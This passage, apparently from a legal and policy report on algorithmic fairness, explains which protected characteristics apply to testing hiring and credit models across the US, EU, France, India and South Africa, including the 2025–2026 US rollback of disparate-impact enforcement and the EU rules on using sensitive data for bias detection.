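The law that applies usually depends on where people live, work or have applied to work, and seldom on where the developer is based. Nafeesa Syeed, a South Asian-American journalist who worked for Bloomberg in Washington, D.C., said that the company had denied her posts in New York because of her race and sex. Bloomberg argued that New York's discrimination laws did not protect someone who neither lived nor worked there. In 2024 the state's highest court held that the laws also protect people from elsewhere who seek a job based there. A researcher who went by Syeed's home address would have used Washington's list of protected characteristics, which includes political affiliation, instead of New York City's, which does not.

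Several lists of protected characteristics often apply at once. An employer in New York City has to follow city, state and federal law, so the researcher should combine the grounds from all three. Small employers are exempt from some of these laws. The federal ban on age discrimination applies to employers with at least 20 staff, the federal ban on race and sex discrimination applies to those with at least 15, and most of the city's law applies to those with at least four. Someone who checked only federal law for a firm with 17 staff would leave out age.

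The same software can be subject to different lists of protected characteristics in different sectors. Suppose a South African company sells one scoring model to employers and landlords. The list that applies to employers includes political opinion, but the Equality Act, which applies to landlords, does not name it. A tenant whom the model rejects for supporting an opposition party would first have to persuade a court that this is as serious as discrimination on a listed ground.

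Whether a public or private body uses the system matters most where the main list of protected characteristics is in a constitution. In India, for example, most of the constitutional grounds apply to a state government hiring clerks but not to a private bank.

It is not always clear who counts as the user. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and been rejected every time. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed because Workday might have acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. A supplier should therefore check the lists of protected characteristics that bind its customers.

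A researcher who has found the right list of protected grounds also needs to know which kinds of discrimination the law covers for each ground. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers from rejecting someone because of a genetic test, but it expressly rules out claims about neutral practices that happen to disadvantage people with a genetic condition. A study of gaps in outcomes needs the shorter list of grounds for which the law also covers neutral practices with unequal effects. That list has been changing in the United States since 2025.

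### The American retreat from disparate impact

The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991 (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told all federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order (*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, Federal Register, 2025) argues that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will choose people by race to even out the numbers. It also describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, which overstates the law because an employer can still justify the practice that caused the difference.

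An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but it can stop the government from enforcing one. In September 2025 the EEOC announced that it would end investigations that rested only on disparate impact, according to a letter of protest from the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott. The Justice Department removed disparate impact in December from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Other agencies followed in 2026:

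- The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding its rule, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- The Education Department did the same in July for school policies, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces credit law against some lenders, had stopped bringing such claims by August (Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

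Credit law changed the most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. For decades, these rules included an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. The bureau deleted that test in a rule of 22 April 2026, in force since 21 July, which also states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

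The rule did not change the Act's grounds, which, as LexBlog notes, include marital status and income from public assistance as well as race and sex. It amends only Regulation B, so it could not change housing, employment or state law. This matters for home loans because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate impact claims. The table shows the position in December 2026 for a private company under the main federal statutes.

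| Decision | Grounds on which effects can still support a claim | Grounds that now cover only treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability; age from 40, though two appeals courts exclude job applicants | Genetic information |
| Renting out a flat | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children | None |
| Mortgage | The same seven as for renting | Marital status, age, public assistance, exercise of credit rights |
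| Car loan | None under the current regulation | All the grounds in the credit statute |

The law on whether a bank may discriminate by race is the same for mortgages and car loans, but the rules that matter for a study of approval rates differ between the two.

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact rule. The court decisions on disparate impact would stand without the rule, so Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advised landlords to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects. The proposal was not yet final in August, when HUD (2026) made a second proposal covering organisations it funds.

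Two lawsuits challenge the credit rule. Housing groups and two firms that test lenders' models filed the first on 27 May 2026 in Washington, D.C. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while she considers the case. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

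The central dispute is about the wording of the credit statute, which lacks the phrases about consequences that the Supreme Court relied on in housing and employment cases. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. The challengers can point out that congressional committee reports endorsed an effects test in the 1970s and that regulators applied one for decades. A win might not help borrowers whom lenders reject in the meantime, because the statute protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

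In employment, the government now interprets the statute differently, although its text has not changed. A Justice Department opinion presumes that hiring procedures are related to the job and would allow liability only where no such link is plausible. Former EEOC leaders reply that this contradicts Title VII, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The choice of interpretation would probably decide a case about a model that marks down applicants for career breaks. An employer could easily give a plausible reason for preferring recent experience, but would find it much harder to prove that the job requires an unbroken career.

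The EEOC's plan to withdraw its 1978 guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, has also moved forward. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan had reached the White House for review by October. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

Disparate impact law has also protected people on grounds that no federal list contains, such as a criminal record. Police arrest Black Americans at higher rates, so a blanket ban on hiring people with records can have a racial effect. The EEOC's 2012 guidance advised employers on how to screen applicants with records, but the agency voted to rescind it in October 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). New York City restricts such screening under its own law, so the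 vote matters less there than in a state without such a law.

Some states are moving the other way. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith (2026), in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own disparate impact rules since late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association, whose lawyers call these rules the most aggressive in the country, has asked a federal court to strike them down (Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The association argues that lenders could comply only by considering race, which federal law forbids (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

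### What this means for a study of outcomes

Most group fairness measures compare outcomes, so they fit disparate impact much better than disparate treatment. If a lender's model approves 30% of women and 50% of men for car loans, the CFPB's current rule does not treat the gap itself as a possible violation. The gap could still help prove deliberate discrimination through a proxy, which remains illegal, if researchers traced it to a variable that the lender chose because it tracks sex. A study that only compares approval rates would miss such a proxy, so researchers now have more reason to examine a model's inputs and how its developers chose them.

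The mortgage bankers' argument has some force if a lender responds to a gap by giving one group extra points. But a lender can also drop the variable that causes the gap, which changes the score of every applicant the variable affected, whatever their race. Timing also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did much better than Black ones. The court added that, when designing a test, employers may consider how to make it fair to all groups. Testing a hiring model before anyone applies is therefore legally safer than discarding its ranking afterwards.

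Fewer companies may run such tests. The two testing firms joined the first lawsuit because they expect to lose business. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. That is true of the credit rule, but a mortgage lender that stopped testing could still face a claim under housing law.

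Public data on small business loans will also become less useful. Because of cuts the CFPB made to reporting requirements on 1 May 2026, lenders will no longer have to report detailed racial categories, reasons for denials, or whether LGBTQI+ people own the business. A researcher could not, for example, compare applicants of Chinese and Indian origin using a single category for Asian owners.

A study of outcomes should therefore name the statute as well as the protected ground. A finding that a model disadvantages women can indicate a possible violation in mortgage lending but a lawful disparity in car loans, though both may be equally unfair to the women concerned.

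### Laws that require tests of AI systems

The laws discussed so far ban discrimination, but most do not require anyone to check for it. A few newer laws deal with AI systems directly. They differ in whether they require a test and whether they name the groups to compare.

| Law | Groups it names for testing | Is testing compulsory? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City: Local Law 144 of 2021 | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two | Yes, within the year before use | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
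| California: employment regulations on automated decisions | None, but all the state's employment grounds apply | No | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Colorado: AI law of 2024, replaced in 2026 | None in the replacement | Not in the replacement | Replacement due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| EU: AI Act of 2024 | None | Developers must examine their data for bias | Duties for hiring systems due to start on 2 December 2027 |

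New York City's law is the most specific. An independent auditor calculates the selection rate for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for each combination, such as Hispanic women. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest one. If the model gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose ratio for women is 0.6 complies with the audit law by publishing that number, though it may have broken the city's separate ban on discrimination.

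That ban covers about twenty grounds, so an employer can complete the audit without learning anything about age, disability or caregiving. The law also applies only to tools that largely replace human judgment. An employer can decide it is exempt because its managers weigh the ranking against other information. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of 32 companies. The city had found one possible violation among them, and the state's auditors found at least 17.

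California's regulations, by contrast, do not require employers to test, but a court may consider whether an employer did, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that tested only for sex and race would therefore have little relevant testing to show a court in a case about religion. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years.

Colorado's 2024 law would have gone furthest. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by important AI systems and to assess the systems' impact. Its list of protected characteristics included reproductive health and limited proficiency in English, which few American lists name. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026. The new version mainly requires companies to tell people that a system is in use, explain bad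 outcomes to them and let them ask for human review. A researcher who used the 2024 list as Colorado's legal standard would be testing against a law that never took effect. The state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Developers of such software must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The Act doesn't list protected characteristics for this purpose, so developers have to consult the directives and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Neither lists surname or place of residence, so a developer who checked only EU law could miss two grounds on which employers in France may not discriminate. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They will also apply to developers outside the EU whose systems produce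 results for use in the EU.

### One employer in four places

Suppose the private employer that ranks CVs in New York City, France, India and South Africa has at least 20 staff in each place. The table combines the laws that apply to its hiring. A dash means no law clearly bars the employer from rejecting applicants on that ground.

| Ground | New York City | France | India | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
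| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being transgender | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under sex and gender |
| HIV status | Under disability | Under health | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes | Unclear for private hiring | Yes |
| Race, ethnic origin or caste | Yes | Yes | Only through the ban on untouchability | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Age | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
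| Marital status or family situation | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Political opinion | Some activity outside work | Yes | – | Yes |
| Language | Partly, under national origin | Speaking a language other than French | – | Yes |
| Genetic characteristics | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Body or appearance | Height and weight | Physical appearance | – | – |
| Criminal record | Yes | – | – | – |
| Surname or place of residence | – | Yes | – | – |
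| Economic vulnerability | – | Yes | – | – |

South Africa's list is open, so a court there could still accept some of the grounds marked with a dash.

Only three grounds clearly apply in all four places: sex, being transgender and HIV status. Hardly any fairness study has examined HIV status. Race, one of the two attributes that fairness researchers study most, is not on the list because India has no general ban on racial or caste discrimination in private hiring.

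If the Indian employer were a government department, the constitution and the disability act would add religion, race or caste, sexual orientation and disability to the overlap. Someone who did not check whom these laws bind would report an overlap of seven grounds instead of three.

Three grounds are too few for a useful common test. A better test would start with the grounds in the first nine rows of the table, which all apply in at least New York City, France and South Africa. In India, the employer would be testing for several of these by choice, and it should say so in its report. The employer would then add local grounds, such as surname and residence in France and criminal record in New York City.

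The four places also differ in whether applicants can challenge a model for its effects. If the model lowers scores for career breaks and so selects fewer women, an applicant in France or South Africa can complain of indirect discrimination. An applicant in New York City can bring a disparate impact claim under federal, state or city law, even if the EEOC will not investigate it. India's Supreme Court recognised indirect discrimination in 2021, in a case about women army officers, but the case concerned the state's constitutional duties. The Indian statute that bans sex discrimination in recruitment does not mention indirect discrimination, so a woman in Mumbai whose score was lowered for a career break might have no clear claim.

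## Turning a legal ground into measured groups

Once a researcher knows which grounds apply, she has to find or build a dataset column for each one and decide what values it can take. A statute may list "ethnic origin" when the dataset records only where people were born. If the column measures the ground poorly, she can miss discrimination that a court would recognise, or report a gap between groups that has little to do with the ground.

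### Ethnic origin

Anelia Nikolova runs a grocer's shop in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. Around 2000 the electricity company put the district's meters on pylons, six to seven metres up, while in other districts it put them at 1.70 metres, where customers could read them. It later said it wanted to stop tampering. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice described ethnic groups as groups in society that share, in particular, a nationality, religion, language, culture, traditions and background. The Roma fit that description. Nikolova is not Roma, but the court held that EU law could protect her too, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

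A study that compared Roma with non-Roma customers would put Nikolova in the comparison group, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. Comparing districts would work better here, because the company had decided by district where to put the meters.

Country of birth is a common substitute for ethnic origin, but the court has held that it does not establish ethnic origin by itself. Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina and became a Danish citizen in 2000. When he and his Danish-born partner applied for a car loan, the lender asked only him for a passport or residence permit, because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU and its close trading partners. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It reasoned that ethnic origin depends on several factors, some of them subjective, and that nobody can presume that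 each country has only one ethnic group. It also reasoned that the lender's rule applied to everyone born outside those countries, so it did not put any particular ethnic group at a disadvantage.

The part about indirect discrimination is hard to accept, because the rule would affect many people from minorities but almost no ethnic Danes. The Dutch equality body has declined to interpret the Dutch ground of race so narrowly. According to Chopin and Germaine, it believes that doing so would significantly lower the level of protection.

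The court took a somewhat broader view in its 2025 ruling on Denmark's housing law about "non-Western" immigrants. According to its press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), birthplace or nationality alone still does not establish ethnic origin, but a disadvantage can count as ethnic discrimination even if it affects more than one ethnic group. The Danish category shows that one label can combine very different groups. "Western" covers the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and a few small European countries, so an engineer from Japan and a refugee from Somalia are both classed as non-Western.

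The court left it to Danish judges to decide whether this category was really about ethnic origin. In November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court found no direct discrimination and ruled against tenants in Helsingør who had lost their homes under such a housing plan. Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026) quotes their lawyer's complaint that the judges had read the law but not listened to his argument about what happens in reality.

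Official categories also change. From 1850 to 1920, US censuses used the category "Mulatto" for people of mixed Black and white ancestry. In 1997 the government split "Asian or Pacific Islander" in two. The Adult dataset comes from 1994, so it has the combined category, and a researcher cannot use it to compare Koreans with Samoans. In 2024 the government decided to ask about race and Hispanic origin in a single question and to give Middle Eastern and North African people, whom it had counted as white, their own category. It gave agencies five years to switch.

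Between 2010 and 2020, the number of Americans the census recorded as having two or more races rose from 9 million to 33.8 million. The Census Bureau attributed much of the increase to changes in how it worded the questions and coded the answers. A researcher who compares a hiring model's results for multiracial applicants across those years could therefore be comparing quite different groups of people.

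Racial categories also differ between countries. South African employers report their staff as African, Coloured, Indian or white. "Coloured" is the usual local term for a community of mixed ancestry. An employer that ranks CVs in both New York City and South Africa needs different racial categories in each place.

### Sex

In 2018 the Scottish Parliament set a target for women to make up half of the non-executive members of public boards. The Scottish government's guidance counted trans women as women if they had a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal sex. The campaign group For Women Scotland challenged the guidance, and in April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously in its favour. The court held that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act mean biological sex, whether or not someone has a certificate. It reasoned in part that the Act's rules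 on pregnancy would make little sense otherwise.

Trans people still have protection after the ruling, since gender reassignment is a separate ground in Britain. A trans woman can also claim sex discrimination if an employer rejects her because he believes she is biologically female.

Under Ireland's Gender Recognition Act of 2015, a gender recognition certificate changes a person's legal sex "for all purposes". Britain's act of 2004 uses similar words but allows exceptions, and the UK Supreme Court held that the Equality Act is one of them. A trans woman with a certificate is therefore a woman under Irish law but counts as a man under the British ground of sex.

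The definition of "woman" usually makes little difference to a selection rate. Suppose a model selects 300 of 1,000 women, five of whom are trans. If the researcher moves those five to the other group, the women's rate stays between 29.6% and 30.2%, whatever the model did with the five. But the model could have rejected all five for being trans. Comparing women with men would not reveal this, so testing for it requires a separate attribute that records whether someone is trans.

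Assigning non-binary people to groups raises a different problem. Wang points out that counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative, but that counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman contradicts the meaning of "non-binary".

### Age

Age is a number, but laws differ in which ages they protect. Swedish law defines age as the length of a person's life to date. Most EU countries protect all ages, though Irish employment law excludes people of compulsory school age. The US statute on age discrimination in employment protects people aged 40 and over.

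Researchers often use age cut-offs that match none of these laws. Simson and colleagues looked at nine papers that used Bank, a dataset about a Portuguese bank's customers, and found three ways of dividing people into two age groups. One of these ways put everyone from 25 to 59 in one group and everyone younger or older in the other. Wang criticises a well-known test of language models for comparing people over 60 with younger people, and suggests that the American threshold of 40 would have been easier to justify.

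The choice of age groups can determine whether a study finds a gap. In a hypothetical test, 100 people in each of four age bands apply for a job. The model selects 20 of those under 25, 60 of those aged 25 to 39, 60 of those aged 40 to 59, and 20 of those aged 60 or over. A study that compares all four bands finds a gap, but one that compares applicants under 40 with those aged 40 or over finds none, because the model selects 80 of the 200 people in each group.

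| Groups compared | Selection rates | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and over; under 40 | 40%; 40% | 1.00 |
| 60 and over; under 60 | 20%; 47% | 0.43 |
| 25 to 59; everyone else | 60%; 20% | 0.33 |

Dividing applicants at 40, the American threshold, hides the problem in this case because the oldest and youngest applicants do equally badly. The threshold determines who can sue, but not always whom they can compare themselves with. In 1996 the US Supreme Court held that a worker over 40 can bring a claim after losing out to someone substantially younger, even if that person is also over 40. Appeals courts disagree about neutral rules that disadvantage only the oldest workers. The court in Philadelphia lets workers over 50 compare themselves with those in their forties, but the court that covers New York does not.

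A researcher should therefore keep age in years or narrow bands for as long as possible. She can still report the result for people over 40 where American law makes it relevant. In France, she would also need the result for the under-25s.

### Disability

EU directives do not define disability, so the Court of Justice has defined it as a long-term impairment which, together with various barriers, may hinder a person's full participation in working life. A wheelchair user's difficulty at work, for example, comes partly from the stairs. Chopin and Germaine list nine member states, including Austria, Ireland and Poland, whose definitions mention the impairment and its limitations but not the barriers. Courts can still take barriers into account, and in 2023 an Austrian court found that the stigma attached to HIV was itself a barrier that made a person disabled.

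Definitions also differ in other ways:

| Place | Who counts as disabled in discrimination law |
|---|---|
| Germany | Someone whose impairment will probably last more than six months |
| Great Britain | Someone whose impairment has a substantial effect on daily life for at least 12 months; people with cancer or HIV count from diagnosis |
| Ireland | Can include someone on fairly short sick leave, or someone who may become disabled in future |
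| Sweden | In practice, someone whom the employer believed to be disabled |
| United States | Someone whose impairment substantially limits a major life activity, who has a history of one, or whom the employer treats as impaired |

An applicant who has just recovered from eight months of depression may count as disabled in Germany, but in Britain only if the depression is likely to return.

A yes/no column cannot record these differences, and its values depend on the survey question. The US census survey behind Folktables asks about difficulty with hearing, seeing, remembering or concentrating, walking, dressing and running errands. Someone with well-controlled diabetes could truthfully answer no to all, though American law normally treats diabetes as a disability.

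The column also combines people who have little in common. Suppose software scores video interviews, and 40 disabled people apply. The software passes 15 of the 30 who have difficulty walking and none of the 10 who have a speech impairment. If 40% of other applicants pass, the pass rate for disabled applicants is 37.5%, only 2.5 percentage points lower, even though the software rejected everyone with a speech impairment.

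Even detailed categories would miss part of the legal question. EU law requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, such as different equipment or hours, and in most member states failing to do so is discrimination. A researcher studying this would have to record whether applicants needed an adjustment, such as a written interview, and whether they got it.

### One-sided grounds and mistaken assumptions

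Some grounds protect everyone. Men can sue for sex discrimination, and the definitions of sexual orientation in Bulgaria, Finland, Ireland and Sweden include heterosexuality. In 2025 the US Supreme Court ruled for Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who said that her employer had preferred gay colleagues. The court held unanimously that members of majority groups do not need stronger evidence than anyone else.

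Other grounds protect only one side. In Britain and the United States, people without disabilities cannot complain that an employer favoured disabled people. If a hiring model selects 50% of disabled applicants and 40% of others, the gap gives nobody a disability claim. If it selects 50% of women and 40% of men, the men may have a claim for sex discrimination. A measure that reports the size of a gap but not its direction treats the two results alike.

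The law may also protect people from discrimination based on a trait they do not have. French law, for example, bans discrimination based on a person's "real or assumed" ethnic origin. Chopin and Germaine report that ten member states, including Belgium, Greece, Ireland and Spain, explicitly protect both people wrongly assumed to have a trait and people who associate with those who have it. Czech law protects only the first group. Bulgaria's statute covers both, but its courts often require the person to actually have the trait.

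This matters for a model that reads CVs, because it can respond only to what the CV contains. Suppose the model gives lower scores to applicants with Pakistani surnames, and a white British woman has taken her husband's surname, Khan. If the researcher groups applicants by the ethnicity they report, her low score will lower the white average and make the gap look smaller. Grouping applicants by the ethnicity their names suggest would instead count her score as evidence of the bias that caused it.

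The right grouping depends on the purpose. Wang cites earlier arguments that race is several variables, including how people identify, what they look like and how others classify them. A researcher who wants to find out whether a model reacts to signs of ethnicity should vary those signs in fictional CVs. But she needs to know which applicants belong to an ethnic group to test whether a neutral rule, such as a preference for certain universities, disadvantages that group.

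### Reducing six racial groups to two

Researchers often simplify the groups further once they have the data. The COMPAS dataset, about defendants in Florida, has six racial categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Simson and colleagues examined 69 papers that used it and could work out how 59 of them had handled race. They found eight methods. Thirty-eight papers deleted some groups, 20 merged groups, and only one kept all six. Fifty-three of the 59 ended up with just two groups.

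The most common method was to keep only African-American and Caucasian defendants. This removes about one in seven of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's main file. The 637 Hispanic defendants it removes are numerous enough to study, though the 18 Native Americans and 32 Asians are arguably too few for reliable error rates.

Merging groups keeps everyone in the data but can hide a gap. Suppose a hiring model selects 30 of 100 Black applicants, 50 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Hispanic applicants. The rate for Black applicants is 0.6 times the rate for white applicants, which fails the American four-fifths rule. If the researcher merges the white and Hispanic applicants into "other", their combined rate is 35%, and the ratio rises to 0.86, which passes. The Hispanic applicants, who had the lowest selection rate, are now in the group that appears to be favoured. Grazioso and colleagues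 warn of a similar problem when a model sorts people into more than two outcomes and researchers compare one outcome with all the rest.

Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers reduce race to two groups partly because many fairness methods are easier to use with two groups, and because doing so makes methods easier to compare. Using two groups may be acceptable in a first test of a new method, if the paper says so, but it is a poor basis for claiming that the method makes decisions fair "by race".

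### How grouping changes which model looks fairest

Simson and colleagues also tested whether such choices affect conclusions. They used the Bank dataset, which describes telephone calls in which a bank tried to sell savings deposits, and the task is to predict which customers will accept. The nine papers that used this dataset had seven different combinations of choices about which version of the data to use, whether to protect age, job or marital status, and how to divide people by age.

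For each combination, Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 models and ranked them twice, once by F1 score and once by *equalized odds*. F1 score measures how well a model finds the customers who accept without wrongly including many who refuse. Equalized odds compares groups' error rates, both among customers who accepted and among those who refused. The researchers then calculated how well the rankings agreed across the seven combinations, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

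The rankings by F1 score had a mean correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.04 for the rankings by fairness. A company that picked the fairest model under one combination could therefore have picked one of the least fair under another. In one comparison, the second-best model on fairness became the second-worst. Simson and colleagues found similar instability when they tested algorithms designed to be fair.

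Some of this disagreement is to be expected. A model that treats age groups alike may still treat married and single people differently, so rankings for age and for marital status need not match. The models also differed less on the fairness measure than on F1 score, so chance could probably change their order more easily. But a paper that said only that a model was "fair on Bank" would still mislead readers. Simson and colleagues could not tell which attributes were protected in 23 of the 262 prediction experiments they checked, and authors had released code for only 39% of all the experiments.

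### Moving a method from one attribute to another

Many technical papers write the protected attribute as a letter, such as *A*, and add "for example, race or gender". Readers may conclude that a method tested on one attribute will work on any other. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang argues that researchers should explicitly justify each extension of a method from one attribute to another.

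Some of her reasons concern the data. Age changes predictably, gender may change unpredictably, and the way people describe their race can depend on the context, so old records become inaccurate in different ways. American neighbourhoods are often segregated by race but not by sex. Removing addresses from CVs could therefore narrow a racial gap in New York City but would probably do little for the gap between women and men.

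Hate speech detection methods designed for a particular group have worked better than general ones, because people insult different groups in different ways. American law also makes it harder for the government to justify using race in an algorithm than using sex, so a public agency might lawfully correct for sex but not for race.

Most of Wang's evidence is individual examples, which show that a method can fail on a new attribute but not how often it does. She also cites a comparison of 19 methods for keeping models accurate when the data change, which found inconsistent results across datasets and attributes.

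Wang does not think every attribute needs its own methods. Researchers have long compared the wages of men and women, and the same comparison, with little adaptation, could draw attention to discrimination against disabled people that few have measured. But an employer that has reduced its hiring model's bias by sex should repeat the test for disability before saying that the same correction also reduced its bias by disability.

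## Getting the data when law or practice stands in the way

Suppose a company uses software to pick the best candidates from hundreds of application letters, and wants to check whether the software wrongly rejects people with an immigrant background. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch article on the conflict between discrimination law and data protection law, points out that the company needs to know its applicants' ethnicity to do this. EU law generally forbids the company to record that information. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes the same dilemma, in which companies should audit AI systems for discrimination based on characteristics they generally may not collect data about.

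### Protected grounds and special category data

The GDPR's list of special category data overlaps only partly with the grounds in the EU's discrimination directives.

| Characteristic | Ground in the EU directives? | Special category data? |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
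| Disability | Yes | Usually, as health data |
| Illness without disability | No | Yes |
| Political opinions | No | Yes |
| Trade union membership | No | Yes |
| Genetic data | No | Yes |

An employer that asks for applicants' sex and age still needs a legal basis and has to tell them the purpose, but it needs an exception to the ban only for the other four grounds. French law stops employers from rejecting applicants for being trade union members, but the GDPR makes it hard for a researcher to find out who those members are. The GDPR's list also differs from the one in Britain's Equality Act. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018) notes that the GDPR's list omits age, sex and marital status, which the Equality Act protects, but includes political opinions and trade union membership.

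The ban also covers information inferred from other data. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. It held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation and therefore counts as special category data. An employer that guesses ethnicity from surnames therefore generally needs an exception to the ban, as it would if it asked people directly. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* reports that an early draft of the EU's planned GDPR reform would have protected only data that "directly reveals" such facts. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* reports that the Commission dropped that idea before it published the proposal.

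Explicit consent is one of ten exceptions to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data. It is a weak basis for employers because regulators doubt that job applicants can freely refuse.

### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The AI Act has an exception specifically for bias testing. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that the 2024 version applied only to high-risk systems. It also applied only to providers, the companies that develop those systems, so an employer that had bought a CV-ranking model could not have used the exception. That version was due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU replaced it a few days earlier.

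The replacement is Article 4a, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU added in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Both providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) may now process special category data to detect and correct bias, whether or not the system is high-risk. The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

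- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the company documents their access.
- The company does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
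- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was looser, requiring the processing only to be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for the newly covered companies. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's two data protection bodies supported the wider exception but asked legislators to keep the stricter standard and to limit the exception to serious risks. The Council restored strict necessity in its negotiating position (SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*), and the final text keeps it. For the newly covered companies, the bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. One example in the regulation is software that scores applications for public permits. The regulation also states that these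 companies have no duty to run such tests.

The conditions allow a company to use real data only if other data would be inadequate, so an employer testing its hiring should consider fictional CVs first. The employer would have a good argument for using real data to test the effect of a neutral rule, such as a preference for certain universities.

The ban on access by other parties complicates work for outside auditors. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for companies, includes checks on whether they have blocked external access, even through cloud storage, and disabled downloads. One solution is for the employer to run the auditor's code itself and share only the totals for each group. It should keep those totals because it can't recalculate them after deleting the individual records.

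Article 4a permits companies to use sensitive data, but applicants don't have to supply it. The article also doesn't cover university researchers who neither provide nor use the system. They would need another exception, such as the GDPR's exception for scientific research, which depends on EU or national law.

A second part of the Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR. The Commission's text, which the dentists' association CED (2026) reproduces, adds an exception for developing and operating AI, but companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting special category data. The Council of the EU's presidency suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" data, such as a stray mention of someone's illness in training text. That would not help an employer that wants to record ethnicity on purpose. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the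 EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations cannot start until Parliament has one too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### What France, Britain, South Africa and the United States allow

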